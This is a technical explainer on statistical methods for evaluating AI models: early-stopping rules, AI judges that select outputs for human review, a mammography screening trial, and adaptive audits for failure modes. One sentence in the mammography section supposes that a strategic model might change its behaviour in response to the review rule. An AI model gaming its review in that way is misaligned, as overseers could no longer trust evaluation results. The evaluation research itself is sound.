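The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that stops a model evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. As described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), optstop starts with a prior distribution over the model's score and updates it as results arrive. It uses the updated distribution, called the posterior, to calculate a credible interval, which is a range that contains the score with a stated probability under the statistical model's assumptions. By default, optstop ends the evaluation when a 97% interval is narrower than five percentage points. It can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking.

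The tool applies this rule to each test item, which the model may attempt many times, and to the model's overall score on a task. Pilditch tested it in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (right or wrong, graded on a scale, or continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten attempts per item. Pilditch ran all the planned trials and then checked where optstop would have stopped.

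The stopping rule would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping point differed from the full results by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The rule would have skipped an average of 73% of trials in settings with only right-or-wrong scores, compared with 95% in those with continuous scores, because a right-or-wrong score contains less information.

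A narrow interval can be misleading when an event is rare. With a uniform prior, which is simpler than the one optstop uses, 68 trials without a success are enough to make the 97% interval narrower than five points, but the model might still succeed a few percent of the time. So when estimated performance is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. In this example, that raises the requirement from 68 trials to 348. The nine settings did not test this safeguard because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

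The extra caution applies only near zero, because optstop's designers were concerned about missing rare successes at a dangerous or difficult task. A team reviewing outputs for faults is usually concerned about rare failures. If it scores good outputs as 1 and bad ones as 0, a nearly perfect model gets no extra caution. The team should reverse the scores so that the rare event counts as 1.

### When people make the judgments

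The trials in these studies were automated. The stopping rules need only a series of scores, so a team can apply them to human judgments, but it may save less. Some of optstop's savings came from plans with ten attempts per item, while human reviewers usually judge each output only once. They also often give good-or-bad verdicts, the kind of score with the lowest average saving.

Reviewer error changes the numbers more. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of bad outputs but never object to good ones. After 299 approvals in a row, the upper bound is 1% for the rate of bad outputs they would catch and 1.25% for the rate of all bad outputs. To support the claim that fewer than 1% of outputs are bad, the team needs 373 approvals in a row.

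False alarms add more work. If the same reviewers also object to 1% of good outputs, they object to 1% of a flawless model's outputs and 1.79% of the outputs of a model that fails 1% of the time. Telling the two models apart at 20 to 1 takes about 1,420 judgments on average when the model is flawless, even if the team knows the error rates exactly and chooses the best stake. If the reviewers object to 10% of good outputs, the average rises to about 11,500. The team can avoid most of this work by checking each objection carefully, provided the second check rarely overturns a correct objection.

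Reviewers also have to judge the outputs in random order. Pilditch's method assumes that early results are as typical as later ones, and that the order of the items is unrelated to their difficulty. A team that starts with the short outputs violates these assumptions. A reviewer who becomes less careful during the day violates the first, and shuffling the outputs can't fix that.

Reviewers who know the running total may also judge differently, for example by excusing a minor fault when the model needs only one more pass to be cleared. Pocock recommends some secrecy about interim results in clinical trials for a similar reason, since participating doctors may act on differences that are interesting but not yet significant. A review team can keep the total from the reviewers and let someone else decide when to stop.

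Delays are less of a problem for a betting test. If several judgments are still under way when the money reaches 20, a bad verdict may push it back below 20. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20, so a later drop doesn't change the claim's 5% risk. The team should still report the late verdict and fix the fault it revealed.

### Do Bayesian intervals need correction?

Pilditch argues from the stopping rule principle that early stopping does not invalidate Bayesian conclusions. Under this principle, the posterior depends only on the prior and on how probable the data are under each possible rate. The reason for stopping changes neither, so the posterior needs no correction for it.

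In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) instead require an interval that misses the true value at most a stated share of the time, whatever that value is and however the evaluator decides to stop. An interval designed for a fixed number of questions may not meet this requirement when the results determine when to stop.

The earlier example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a team considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, and clears a model once the posterior probability that its failure rate is at least 1% falls below 5%. The team would clear the model after 298 outputs if none is bad, 472 if one is, and 627 if two are. These are almost exactly the three tests that the first team used in turn. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% therefore has about a 9% chance of passing by the 627th output, and it will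 eventually pass if the review can continue forever.

A Bayesian can reply that the team doesn't review the same borderline model repeatedly. If models' failure rates really vary as the prior assumes, at most 5% of the models the team clears have a rate of 1% or more, regardless of why the team stopped each review. But this guarantee is an average over the models the prior expects. If a developer submitted only models with a rate of exactly 1%, every model the team cleared would be cleared wrongly. The frequentist guarantee limits the chance of a false claim at each failure rate, including the borderline one.

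The two approaches agree if the Bayesian uses a different threshold. Suppose the team compares a rate of exactly 1% with an even spread of lower rates, and stops when the data favour the lower rates by 20 to 1. This ratio is the same e-process as the evenly divided bet in the table. It needs no correction, because Ville's inequality limits the risk when the true rate is 1%, and the risk is smaller at higher rates. The dispute is therefore about which quantity the team compares with its limit, and what the team promises when that quantity reaches the limit.

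Optstop's intervals lack the frequentist guarantee that they will contain the true value at the stated rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples and says the tool guarantees the width of its intervals, not how often they contain the true value. Optstop's prior for single items also depends on the data, so the stopping rule principle does not strictly apply there. Pilditch considers this harmless because that prior's influence fades as results arrive, and the overall score uses a fixed prior.

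Optstop is a reasonable choice for deciding how to spend an evaluation budget. But a team should use an anytime-valid test if it tells customers or a regulator that its risk of false clearance is at most 5%, because those customers or that regulator have no reason to share the team's prior.

### Why estimates at an early stop are too extreme

An estimate can be biased even when the decision to stop is valid. Any estimate reflects both the true value and luck, and a rule that stops on good results tends to stop when luck has made the model look better than it is.

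Suppose a model has a failure rate of 0.5%, and the team tests it after 299, 473 and 628 outputs as before. The model passes 47% of the time. When it does, the team has found no bad outputs among 299, one among 473 or two among 628, so it estimates the failure rate at 0%, 0.21% or 0.32%. All three estimates are too low, and the average among the passes is 0.13%, about a quarter of the true rate. A rule that stops on bad results biases the estimate upward instead.

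Early results also vary widely in clinical trials. Pocock describes a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations. At the first of five looks, with 25 patients, tumours had responded in 45% of one group and 21% of the other. At the third look, with 76 patients, the rates were 47% and 45%. At the last, with 126 patients, they were 53% and 34%. Investigators who had stopped at the first look would have reported a larger difference than the final one.

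Skovlund reanalysed a breast cancer trial that ran to its planned end to see when different rules would have stopped it. Pocock's rule with three planned looks would have ended the trial after four years instead of ten. By then, 16% of patients on the drug tamoxifen had relapsed, compared with 27% of the others, a reduction of 42%. After ten years the figures were 44% and 61%, a reduction of 28%. Luck may not fully explain the larger early reduction, because the later figures include more patients and longer follow-up, and a drug's effect can change over time. Skovlund warns that trials stopped early can leave less precise and "possibly exaggerated" estimates, and suggests that unadjusted repeated testing may partly explain why many of their results have not been reproduced.

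Anytime-valid methods do not remove this bias. *CELEUS* notes that its point estimate is unbiased at a fixed sample size, but not necessarily when the stopping point depends on the data. Only the interval keeps its guarantee, so a team that stops early should report the interval first.

If the team also needs an unbiased estimate, it can judge a fixed number of new random outputs after stopping and calculate the failure rate from those alone. For the model with a 0.5% failure rate, 600 new outputs would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.29 percentage points. That is imprecise for such a low rate, but a lucky sample would be no more likely than in any other fixed-size review.

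## Letting an AI judge choose which outputs people review

The tests in the previous section need outputs drawn at random, but a team with an AI judge will usually want people to read the suspicious ones. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and the AI judge flags 100 of them. Reviewers check those 100 and find that 60 are bad. Another 99 bad outputs are among the 9,900 that nobody reads. If the team counts only the bad outputs it found, it will estimate a failure rate of 0.6%, when the true rate is 1.59%.

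The AI judge also looks better than it is. The team knows about only the bad outputs the judge flagged, so the judge seems to catch them all, but it caught only 60 of 159, or 38%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when the result of a screening test decides who gets the definitive test. Ham and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, which showed that the analysis has to take this selection into account. Reviewing the flagged outputs more carefully doesn't help, because the 99 missed ones are all among the outputs the judge didn't flag.

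### Weighting each judgment

The team can correct the estimate by also reviewing a random share of the unflagged outputs. Suppose it reviews all 100 flagged outputs and each of the others with 5% probability. It will review about 495 of the others and find about five bad ones. Each of these five stands for 20 bad outputs, since the team reviewed about one in 20 of the unflagged outputs. The estimate is therefore 60 + 5 × 20 = 160 bad outputs, or 1.6%.

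This method is called inverse-probability weighting because it weights each verdict by one divided by the output's probability of being reviewed. A verdict counts once if the team was certain to review the output, 20 times if the probability was 5%, and 100 times if it was 1%.

The team has to know every review probability and set it before seeing the reviewer's verdict. Every output also needs a positive probability, since no weight can make up for outputs that have no chance of being reviewed. The method fails if a reviewer quietly skips the long outputs in the random sample, because those outputs then have a real review probability of zero, whatever the team recorded.

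In the example, the estimate has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points with about 595 judgments. If the team had ignored the flags and drawn the same number at random from all 10,000 outputs, the standard error would have been 0.50. The flags help only a little because most of the uncertainty comes from the 99 bad outputs that the judge missed.

Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers object to just 1% of good outputs, they will raise about five false objections in the random sample, as many as there are real faults. The estimated failure rate then rises from 1.6% to about 2.6%. The team can prevent this by rechecking each objection in the random sample, which takes little work because there are only about ten.

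### Using the scores as a correction

So far the AI judge has only influenced which outputs people review. Its scores can also make the estimate more precise. Let *m*ᵢ be the judge's probability that output *i* is bad and πᵢ the output's review probability. *R*ᵢ is 1 if the team reviews the output and 0 if not, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the output is bad and 0 if it is good. With *N* outputs, the estimated failure rate is

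(1/*N*) Σ [ *m*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ/πᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) ].

The first term uses the judge's prediction for every output. The second corrects the prediction wherever a person has checked it.

The estimate is unbiased because *R*ᵢ/πᵢ is 1 on average. Output *i* therefore contributes *m*ᵢ + (*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ on average, whatever its score *m*ᵢ. Suppose a bad output (*y*ᵢ = 1) has a score of 0.1 and a review probability of 5%. It contributes 0.1 if nobody reviews it and 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 18.1 if somebody does. The average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 18.1 = 1, which equals *y*ᵢ.

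A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average. If the judge gave every output a score of 50%, the standard error in the example would rise from 0.43 to 2.2 points. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) proves a similar result for anytime-valid tests. With its method, evidence accumulates more slowly when predictions are bad, but the error limit still holds.

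Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference when every output has the same review probability, and active inference when the predictions also help set the probabilities. The number of human judgments it saves depends on how accurate the judge is compared with the model. Suppose 20% of outputs are bad, and the judge labels each output good or bad and is wrong on 5% of them, with misses and false alarms equally common. If every output has the same review probability, the correction lowers the variance per human judgment from 0.16 to 0.05, so the team needs less than a third as many judgments.

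Now suppose only 1% of outputs are bad and the judge errs on 1% of all outputs. The variance is 0.0099 without the correction and 0.01 with it, so the team saves nothing. The judge is right 99% of the time, but it errs as often as the model it is checking. Giving its predictions less weight would recover some savings. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that this kind of correction saves at most half of the human judgments if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit probably applies often, because a developer testing its newest model may have no better model to use as the judge.

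### Reviewing where the human verdict is least predictable

If the team can choose the review probabilities freely, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of judgments. This method, from a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, sets each output's review probability in proportion to the standard deviation of the human verdict, given what the team knows before the review. If an output is bad with probability *p*, this standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when *p* is 50% and about 0.1 when *p* is 1%. The team therefore reviews an output with a 50% chance of being bad about five times as often as one with a 1% chance.

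The proportionality follows from comparing how much more review of different outputs would lower the variance of the estimate. An output whose verdict has standard deviation σ adds an amount proportional to σ²/π to that variance, so raising π slightly lowers it at a rate proportional to σ²/π². The allocation is best when this rate is the same for every output, which makes π proportional to σ.

In the opening example, 60% of flagged outputs and 1% of the others are bad. With 595 judgments, Neyman allocation would assign only about 28 to the 100 flagged outputs and the rest to the unflagged ones. This lowers the standard error from 0.43 to 0.41 points but leaves about 43 bad flagged outputs unread. Most teams would do better to review every flagged output and accept the slightly less precise estimate.

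*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines Neyman allocation with a confidence sequence, so the team can stop reviewing whenever the interval is narrow enough. The method, AAELI, has four steps.

1. It reviews outputs with equal probability until it has at least 30 judgments.
2. It uses these judgments to learn how well the AI judges' scores predict the human verdict, and how much the verdict varies around the prediction.
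3. It sets each new output's review probability in proportion to that variation, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. It updates the predictions as more judgments arrive.

One test of AAELI used Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. The test estimated how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same choice as the person, which was about 62% of the time, using three cheaper models as AI judges. AAELI needed about 870 human judgments on average to get an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. For intervals of the same width, AAELI needed 483 judgments instead of 566 to estimate the average political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 to estimate the share of headlines that were misinformation.

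As with *CELEUS*, these savings are relative to other anytime-valid methods. On Chatbot Arena, a fixed-size random sample of about 360 judgments would give an approximate 95% interval of the same width without an AI judge.

Gao and colleagues also tested the guarantee with simulated AI judges that all scored too high, made highly correlated errors, or failed on the same 8% of items. The intervals kept their stated coverage each time. However, the method assumes human verdicts contain no errors and the mix of outputs stays the same over time.

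### Disagreement is a poor guide

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, reviewing the outputs on which several AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than giving every output the same review probability. Choosing outputs on which the judges were undecided did about as well as equal probabilities, and AAELI's rule needed about 10% fewer judgments. People may find an output easy to judge even when AI judges disagree about it.

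Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, reached a similar conclusion about peer review. They divided the review of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had a language model score all ten. They then asked which aspects a person should also score to predict the paper's overall rating. The best rule picks aspects where human scores vary in ways that affect the rating and that the AI scores don't track. The size of the gap between the AI and human scores doesn't matter. If an AI judge scores every paper two points too high, for example, a constant correction fixes it without a human score.

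With human scores on three of the ten aspects, the prediction error was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten. Rules that picked the aspects with the largest disagreement did substantially worse. A language model extracted the human scores from published reviews, so Tan and colleagues warn that the absolute accuracy is probably overstated.

Some methods choose uncertain cases for review without giving each case a known probability of being reviewed. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) does this to find AI verdicts that people would overturn. This may be a good way to correct individual verdicts, but the reviewed cases alone can't show how often the AI judge is wrong overall, for the same reason that the 100 flagged outputs couldn't show the failure rate.

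### When the AI judge is confident

Under Neyman allocation, people rarely review outputs that the AI judge scores near 0 or 1. This is a problem for a team that tests a claim as human judgments arrive, because a single judgment that contradicts one of these scores can outweigh all the others.

In the betting test from the previous section, a bad output that had a 5% chance of being reviewed counts as 20 bad outputs. The bettor must be able to survive such a loss, so every stake has to be about one-twentieth of what it would be without weights.

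Suppose a team wants to claim that fewer than 1% of outputs are bad. It uses the weighted test of Xu and colleagues without the AI judge's predictions, and gives every output a 5% chance of review. If reviewers find no bad outputs, the bettor's money reaches 20 after about 5,990 outputs. People review about 300 of these, the same number as in the unweighted test.

Now suppose the AI judge flags 10% of the outputs as suspicious, and the team reviews all of these but only 1% of the rest. The stakes must now allow for a bad output that counts 100 times. Even if every reviewed output is good, the money reaches 20 only after about 30,000 outputs and 3,270 judgments. That is eleven times as much reviewing for the same claim, because the smallest review probability limits the stakes and the extra judgments on suspicious outputs don't raise that limit.

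Zhou and colleagues propose SOLD, a method that accounts for this limit. It is designed for a developer who has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy has risen by more than a set tolerance, fallen by more than the tolerance, or stayed within it. Each question has an outcome of 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The AI judge predicts this outcome, and SOLD corrects the predictions with human judgments, as in the formula above.

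In a test of whether accuracy has improved, a question's downside is how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. SOLD keeps each question's review probability at or above *t* times its downside, where *t* grows with the size of the bet. It allocates the remaining reviews where they make the evidence grow fastest. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the error limit approaches zero, no other test that bets on the same corrected estimates needs fewer draws on average.

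In one of the paper's examples, the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version answers a question correctly, and splits the other 1% evenly between a tie and only the old version being correct. The predicted outcome is 0.985, but the actual outcome could be −1, so the downside is 1.985. On a second question, the judge gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one that is right, so the prediction is 0 and the downside is 1. Under Neyman allocation, people review the first question about a sixth as often as the second. Yet the first question restricts the bet about eleven times as much, even though the judge gives its worst outcome a probability of only 0.5%.

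The same reasoning applies to failure rates. A team that wants to show that a model is good should worry most about bad outputs that the AI judge scored as good. Reviewing an output that the judge scored as bad can hardly weaken the claim, because the estimate already counts that output as bad. The minimum review probability should therefore be highest for the outputs that the judge scored best.

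Zhou and colleagues compared SOLD with other ways of choosing questions, using the same betting test for each. They simulated judges of different accuracy and replayed four real model updates on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. In the replays, Claude Opus 5.5 was the AI judge and the answer key stood in for human reviewers. The table shows each method's average number of judgments relative to SOLD.

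| How the team chooses questions | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Equal probabilities, with the judge's correction | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half equal probabilities, with the correction | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Equal probabilities, no AI judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation, with the correction | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Neyman allocation did worse than ignoring the AI judge, and a more accurate judge could make it worse. In the hardest simulated case, accuracy had risen by seven points, the tolerance was five, and there were 3,000 questions. As the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, the number of human judgments Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743, almost the whole pool. A more accurate judge gives more scores near certainty, so Neyman allocation reviews those questions less often and gives more weight to each one where the judge turns out to be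 wrong. SOLD needed 1,535 judgments with an 84.1% accurate judge and 518 with the 99.9% accurate one.

Choosing outputs with equal probability and applying the judge's correction did surprisingly well. It needed 16% to 36% more judgments, but the extra work is worth it for a method that is much easier to run and explain, and most teams should probably start with it.

SOLD also depends on how well the judge's probabilities match its accuracy. With a very overconfident judge, it needed almost twice as many judgments as a version that re-estimated the probabilities from the verdicts so far. When the judge was confidently wrong on 5% of the questions where exactly one version was right, another method sometimes needed 12% fewer judgments than SOLD. These flaws mainly affected the number of judgments needed. Across all methods, only 11 of 384,000 runs with a flawed judge ended in a wrong decision.

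### Counting the AI judge's reports as evidence

SCALE, a test by Ham and colleagues, compares a tolerable failure rate against an unacceptable one. It treats the AI judge's reports as evidence in their own right and requests human judgments only where they add enough information. For each output, SCALE can go directly to a person, use only the AI report, or get the AI report first and then decide whether to send the output to a person.

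The simulation sets the tolerable rate of bad outputs at 10% and the unacceptable rate at 20%, and its AI judge is right 80% of the time on good and bad outputs alike. A human verdict of "bad" doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the unacceptable rate, and "good" multiplies it by 0.89. An AI report of "bad" multiplies it by 1.23, and "good" by 0.92. If a person then confirms that the output is bad, SCALE multiplies the ratio by a further 1.625. This brings the total to 2, the same as for a human verdict alone, so SCALE doesn't count the same evidence twice.

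On average, a human verdict adds five to seven times as much evidence when the AI judge has reported "bad" as when it has reported "good", so SCALE escalates "bad" reports for human review first. This doesn't cause verification bias, because unreviewed outputs still count through their AI reports, and the likelihood ratio accounts for the judge's known error rates.

SCALE splits each error limit between its main test and a fallback test, used if the outputs run out. If the main test gets a share *s* of each limit, it decides for the unacceptable rate when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/(*s*α), and for the tolerable rate when the ratio falls to *s*β. With both limits at 1% and an even split, these boundaries are 200 and 1/200.

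The savings depend on how much more a human judgment costs than an AI report. The table compares SCALE with the cheaper of two simpler tests, one using only people and the other using only the AI judge. Both error limits are 1%.

| Cost of a human judgment, in AI reports | SCALE's saving |
|---|---|
| 2 | None (0.15% more expensive) |
| 5 | 19.7% |
| 10 | 36.4% |
| 20 | 21.0% |
| 50 | Almost none |

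SCALE mostly sends outputs directly to people when human review is cheap, and relies almost entirely on the AI judge when human review is very expensive. With a human cost of 10, tightening both error limits to 0.01% raised the saving to 39.2%.

These figures assume that the team knows the AI judge's error rates exactly, and small mistakes in those rates can change the conclusion. Suppose the judge is right on only 74% of good outputs instead of 80%. If 10% of a model's outputs are bad, the judge will label 31.4% of all its outputs bad. SCALE's expected rate for a model with a 20% failure rate is 32%, so the judge's reports alone would make the tolerable model look unacceptable.

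A team that doesn't know the AI judge's error rates can estimate them from a pilot sample that both the judge and people assess. SCALE then widens its stopping boundaries to allow for mistakes in these estimates. By Ham and colleagues' formula, a pilot with 1,000 good and 1,000 bad outputs leaves a margin of about nine percentage points on each error rate. If 10% of outputs are bad, the team needs about 10,000 outputs to find 1,000 bad ones. At the simulation's costs, this pilot would cost about 120,000 units, while SCALE saves about 625 units per test at the 1% limits.

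Such a pilot would break even only after almost 200 tests, even before accounting for the wider boundaries. A pilot makes sense for a company that uses the same AI judge for years on the same kind of output. If the judge or the model under review changes often, weighting by known review probabilities is safer, because it stays valid even when the judge's error rates are unknown.

### A trial with one or two human readers

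The best real-world evidence on using AI scores to allocate human judgments comes from breast cancer screening. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women, two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

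The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The Lancet published the final results in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

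The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The trial is weak evidence for the claimed 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

Other results were more clearly favourable. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that earlier analyses of the trial found 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more detected cancers, without more false positives. A 44% reduction from two readings per woman leaves about 1.1. A summary by epocrates reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a negative result, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 73.8% in the control group and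 significantly higher with AI support.

The result supports using an AI score to decide which outputs get a second human judgment, but not leaving low-risk outputs unread, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The AI system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from better allocation and how much from better reading. Unlike a tumour, a strategic model might also change its behaviour in response to the review rule.

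The trial's method of measuring missed cancers is also useful for AI review. Symptoms or other examinations reveal interval cancers regardless of the AI system's score, so the comparison largely avoids verification bias. A software team could run a similar trial by randomly assigning code changes to its usual review or to AI-guided review and counting the faults that users report over the next few months. Some faults would never surface, but the team could still tell which process misses more, as long as users are equally likely to notice faults in both groups.

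## When a search for failures may stop

The methods in the previous section estimate how often a model fails, even when an AI judge helps choose which outputs people read. A team may instead want to find failures, whatever their overall rate. It then picks the cases it thinks most likely to go wrong, follows up on each failure it finds, and tries a different approach when the current one stops working.

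The hit rate of a search, which is the share of its cases that fail, depends on the searcher as well as the model. Suppose a model fails on 1% of all requests but on half of those that involve time zones. A searcher who suspects time zones and tests only those requests will have a hit rate of about 50%, while one who tests only sorting functions may find no failures. Neither hit rate is a good estimate of the model's overall failure rate, and weighting can't correct them, because a person following hunches doesn't know how likely they were to pick each case.

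A stopping rule for a search has to treat confirmed failures and runs of clean cases differently. A confirmed failure is real no matter how the searcher found it, but a run of clean cases may mean either that the model is good or that the searcher is looking in the wrong place.

### Two hypotheses in one audit

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, base two hypotheses on this difference. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs, such as 5%, and on which the model's average score is below a standard, such as 85% correct. At each step the auditor, who can be a person or a program, picks a group of at least that size and draws a random case from it.

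The audit tests two hypotheses. The first is that the model has no failure mode. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find one within a budget of *m* cases, meaning that every group it picks from case *m* onward is below the standard. Rejecting the first hypothesis means that the model has a failure mode, while rejecting the second means only that the model has passed this particular audit.

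The team tests each hypothesis with a bet, as in the earlier tests of a failure rate. Suppose the standard is 85% and the first bet is that the model gets only 60% of the chosen cases right. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67, and a right one multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If the model gets exactly 85% of a group right, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. This holds whichever group the auditor picks, so the auditor can choose each case based on all earlier results. If the auditor keeps picking a group with 60% accuracy, the money reaches 20 after about 19 cases on average.

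The second bet starts at case *m* and is on the opposite outcome, that accuracy is above 85%. With an assumed accuracy of 95%, a right answer multiplies the money by 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 and a wrong one by 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. The money reaches 20 after 27 right answers in a row, and each wrong answer cancels about ten right ones.

With a 5% error limit, the joint stopping rule works as follows.

1. The auditor picks a group and draws a random case from it.
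2. A reviewer judges the model's answer, and the team updates the first bet.
3. If the first bet has reached 20, the team stops and reports a failure mode.
4. From case *m* onward, the team also updates the second bet. If that bet has reached 20, the team stops and reports that the model passed the audit.

If the cases run out before either bet reaches 20, the audit is inconclusive. The team doesn't have to split its error limit between the two bets, because it can wrongly reject only one of the two hypotheses. They can't both be true, since the auditor's hypothesis implies that a failure mode exists.

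Two refinements make the first bet more powerful. One uses the results so far to choose how low an accuracy to bet on. The other splits the starting money among bets that begin at different cases, because an auditor needs time to find a weak group and would otherwise lose most of the money in the meantime.

### Why a clean search can't end early

A team can report a failure mode well before case *m*. With the bets above, four wrong answers in a row are enough. But Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability of an anytime-valid test passing a model before case *m* can't exceed the test's error limit, so at a 5% limit, even a flawless model would pass early at most 5% of the time.

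To see why, imagine a budget of 40 cases and two models that behave identically on every group the auditor tries in the first 39. One model is sound, and the other has a weak group that the auditor will turn to at case 40 and then keep testing. The results up to case 39 look the same for both models, so any test must pass them equally often. The test is allowed to pass the faulty model at most 5% of the time, so it can pass the sound one at most 5% of the time too.

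Random sampling avoids this problem because the next output comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so 299 clean random outputs can support a claim about the 300th. In a search, the next place the auditor looks may be the first that contains a failure.

The theorem holds for any *m* the team chooses before the search. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger budget when the stakes are high or the failure mode may be rare. If the aim is to protect a typical user, they suggest setting *m* to the number of cases such a user might try. With *m* at 40 and the bets above, a model can pass no earlier than case 66.

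A pass is strong evidence only if the auditor is good. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a strategy always converges on a failure mode when one exists, then as *m* grows, passing the audit becomes equivalent to having no failure mode. Random sampling combined with a program that learns where the errors are can have this property. But the result concerns the limit of a very long search and doesn't establish how good the same strategy is after 40 cases.

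### Weak searches pass faulty models

The researchers tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated the model's accuracy, setting it below the 85% standard for chemistry and at or above it for biology and physics. Each audit could use up to 250 cases. An auditor who already knew where the fault was could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

Two fixed strategies did much worse, and both often passed the faulty models. One sampled evenly across the known groups, and the other learned where to look from 30 extra cases and never updated. Neither would have settled on the fault, so these passes were not statistical errors. The 5% limit applies to the chance of wrongly claiming that this auditor would not have found a failure mode. It does not limit how often a faulty model passes, and Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a model is robust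 after a weak audit.

An adaptive auditor, which retrained a predictor of the model's accuracy after every case, found the faults much more often. It also needed substantially more cases to pass a sound model, because it kept choosing cases from the groups where the model did worst.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The system met the 83% standard on average but fell short in 11 categories, which even an accurate estimate of the overall rate would not have shown. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing their scores in advance.

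Both experiments used automated auditors, so they provide little evidence of how well people search. A team could test its auditors, like its reviewers, with planted faults and count how often the auditors find one within *m* cases. If they find a planted fault only half the time, a pass is weak evidence that the model has no similar fault.

### What document reviewers do

Lawyers who must hand over the relevant documents in a lawsuit and medical researchers who must collect every study on a question have faced a similar stopping problem for years. A program ranks the documents, people read from the top, and the program updates the ranking as they go. The usual target is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the reviewers have found. In a review of AI outputs, the relevant documents would be the bad outputs in a fixed pool.

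A simple approach is to stop when new finds become much rarer. The knee method locates a bend in the curve of finds against documents read, and stops once the slope after the bend is a small enough fraction of the slope before it. This takes little effort, but it doesn't estimate how many relevant documents remain.

Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, get such an estimate by sampling documents from the ranking instead of reading them in order. Documents near the top are more likely to be selected, but every document except the last has some chance. Each relevant document in the sample counts as one divided by its probability of being included, as in the previous section.

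Suppose reviewers want 90% recall and have found 90 relevant documents, and the method estimates a total of 98 with a standard error of 8. The reviewers have reached their target if the true total is at most 100, since 90/0.9 = 100. The optimistic rule uses the estimate of 98, so the search stops. The conservative rule adds the standard error to get 106, so the search continues.

The table shows the average results of the conservative rule on 30 medical reviews.

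| Target recall | Recall reached | Documents read | Reviews that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 62.5% | 97% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 42.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 78.7% | 33.5% | 37% |

The average recall was close to the target, but at the lower targets at least half of the reviews fell short. On two legal topics with a target of 80%, the rule reached only 68% recall after people had read 79% of the documents. Memory limits had forced the researchers to split that collection into small batches, which made the ranking less efficient. With a target of 100%, the knee method did about as well on the medical reviews, reaching 99.8% recall after 29% of the documents. Knowing how much is left can therefore take a lot of reading.

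Li and Kanoulas attribute the underestimates at lower targets mainly to the rarity of relevant documents. Another likely cause is that stopping at the first favourable estimate introduces bias, as it does when estimating failure rates. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) call this sequential bias in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*.

For example, a team might set aside ten randomly chosen relevant documents and stop when the search has found eight of them. The search's estimated recall is then 80%, but its true recall averages 8/11, or 73%, and is below 80% about two times in three.

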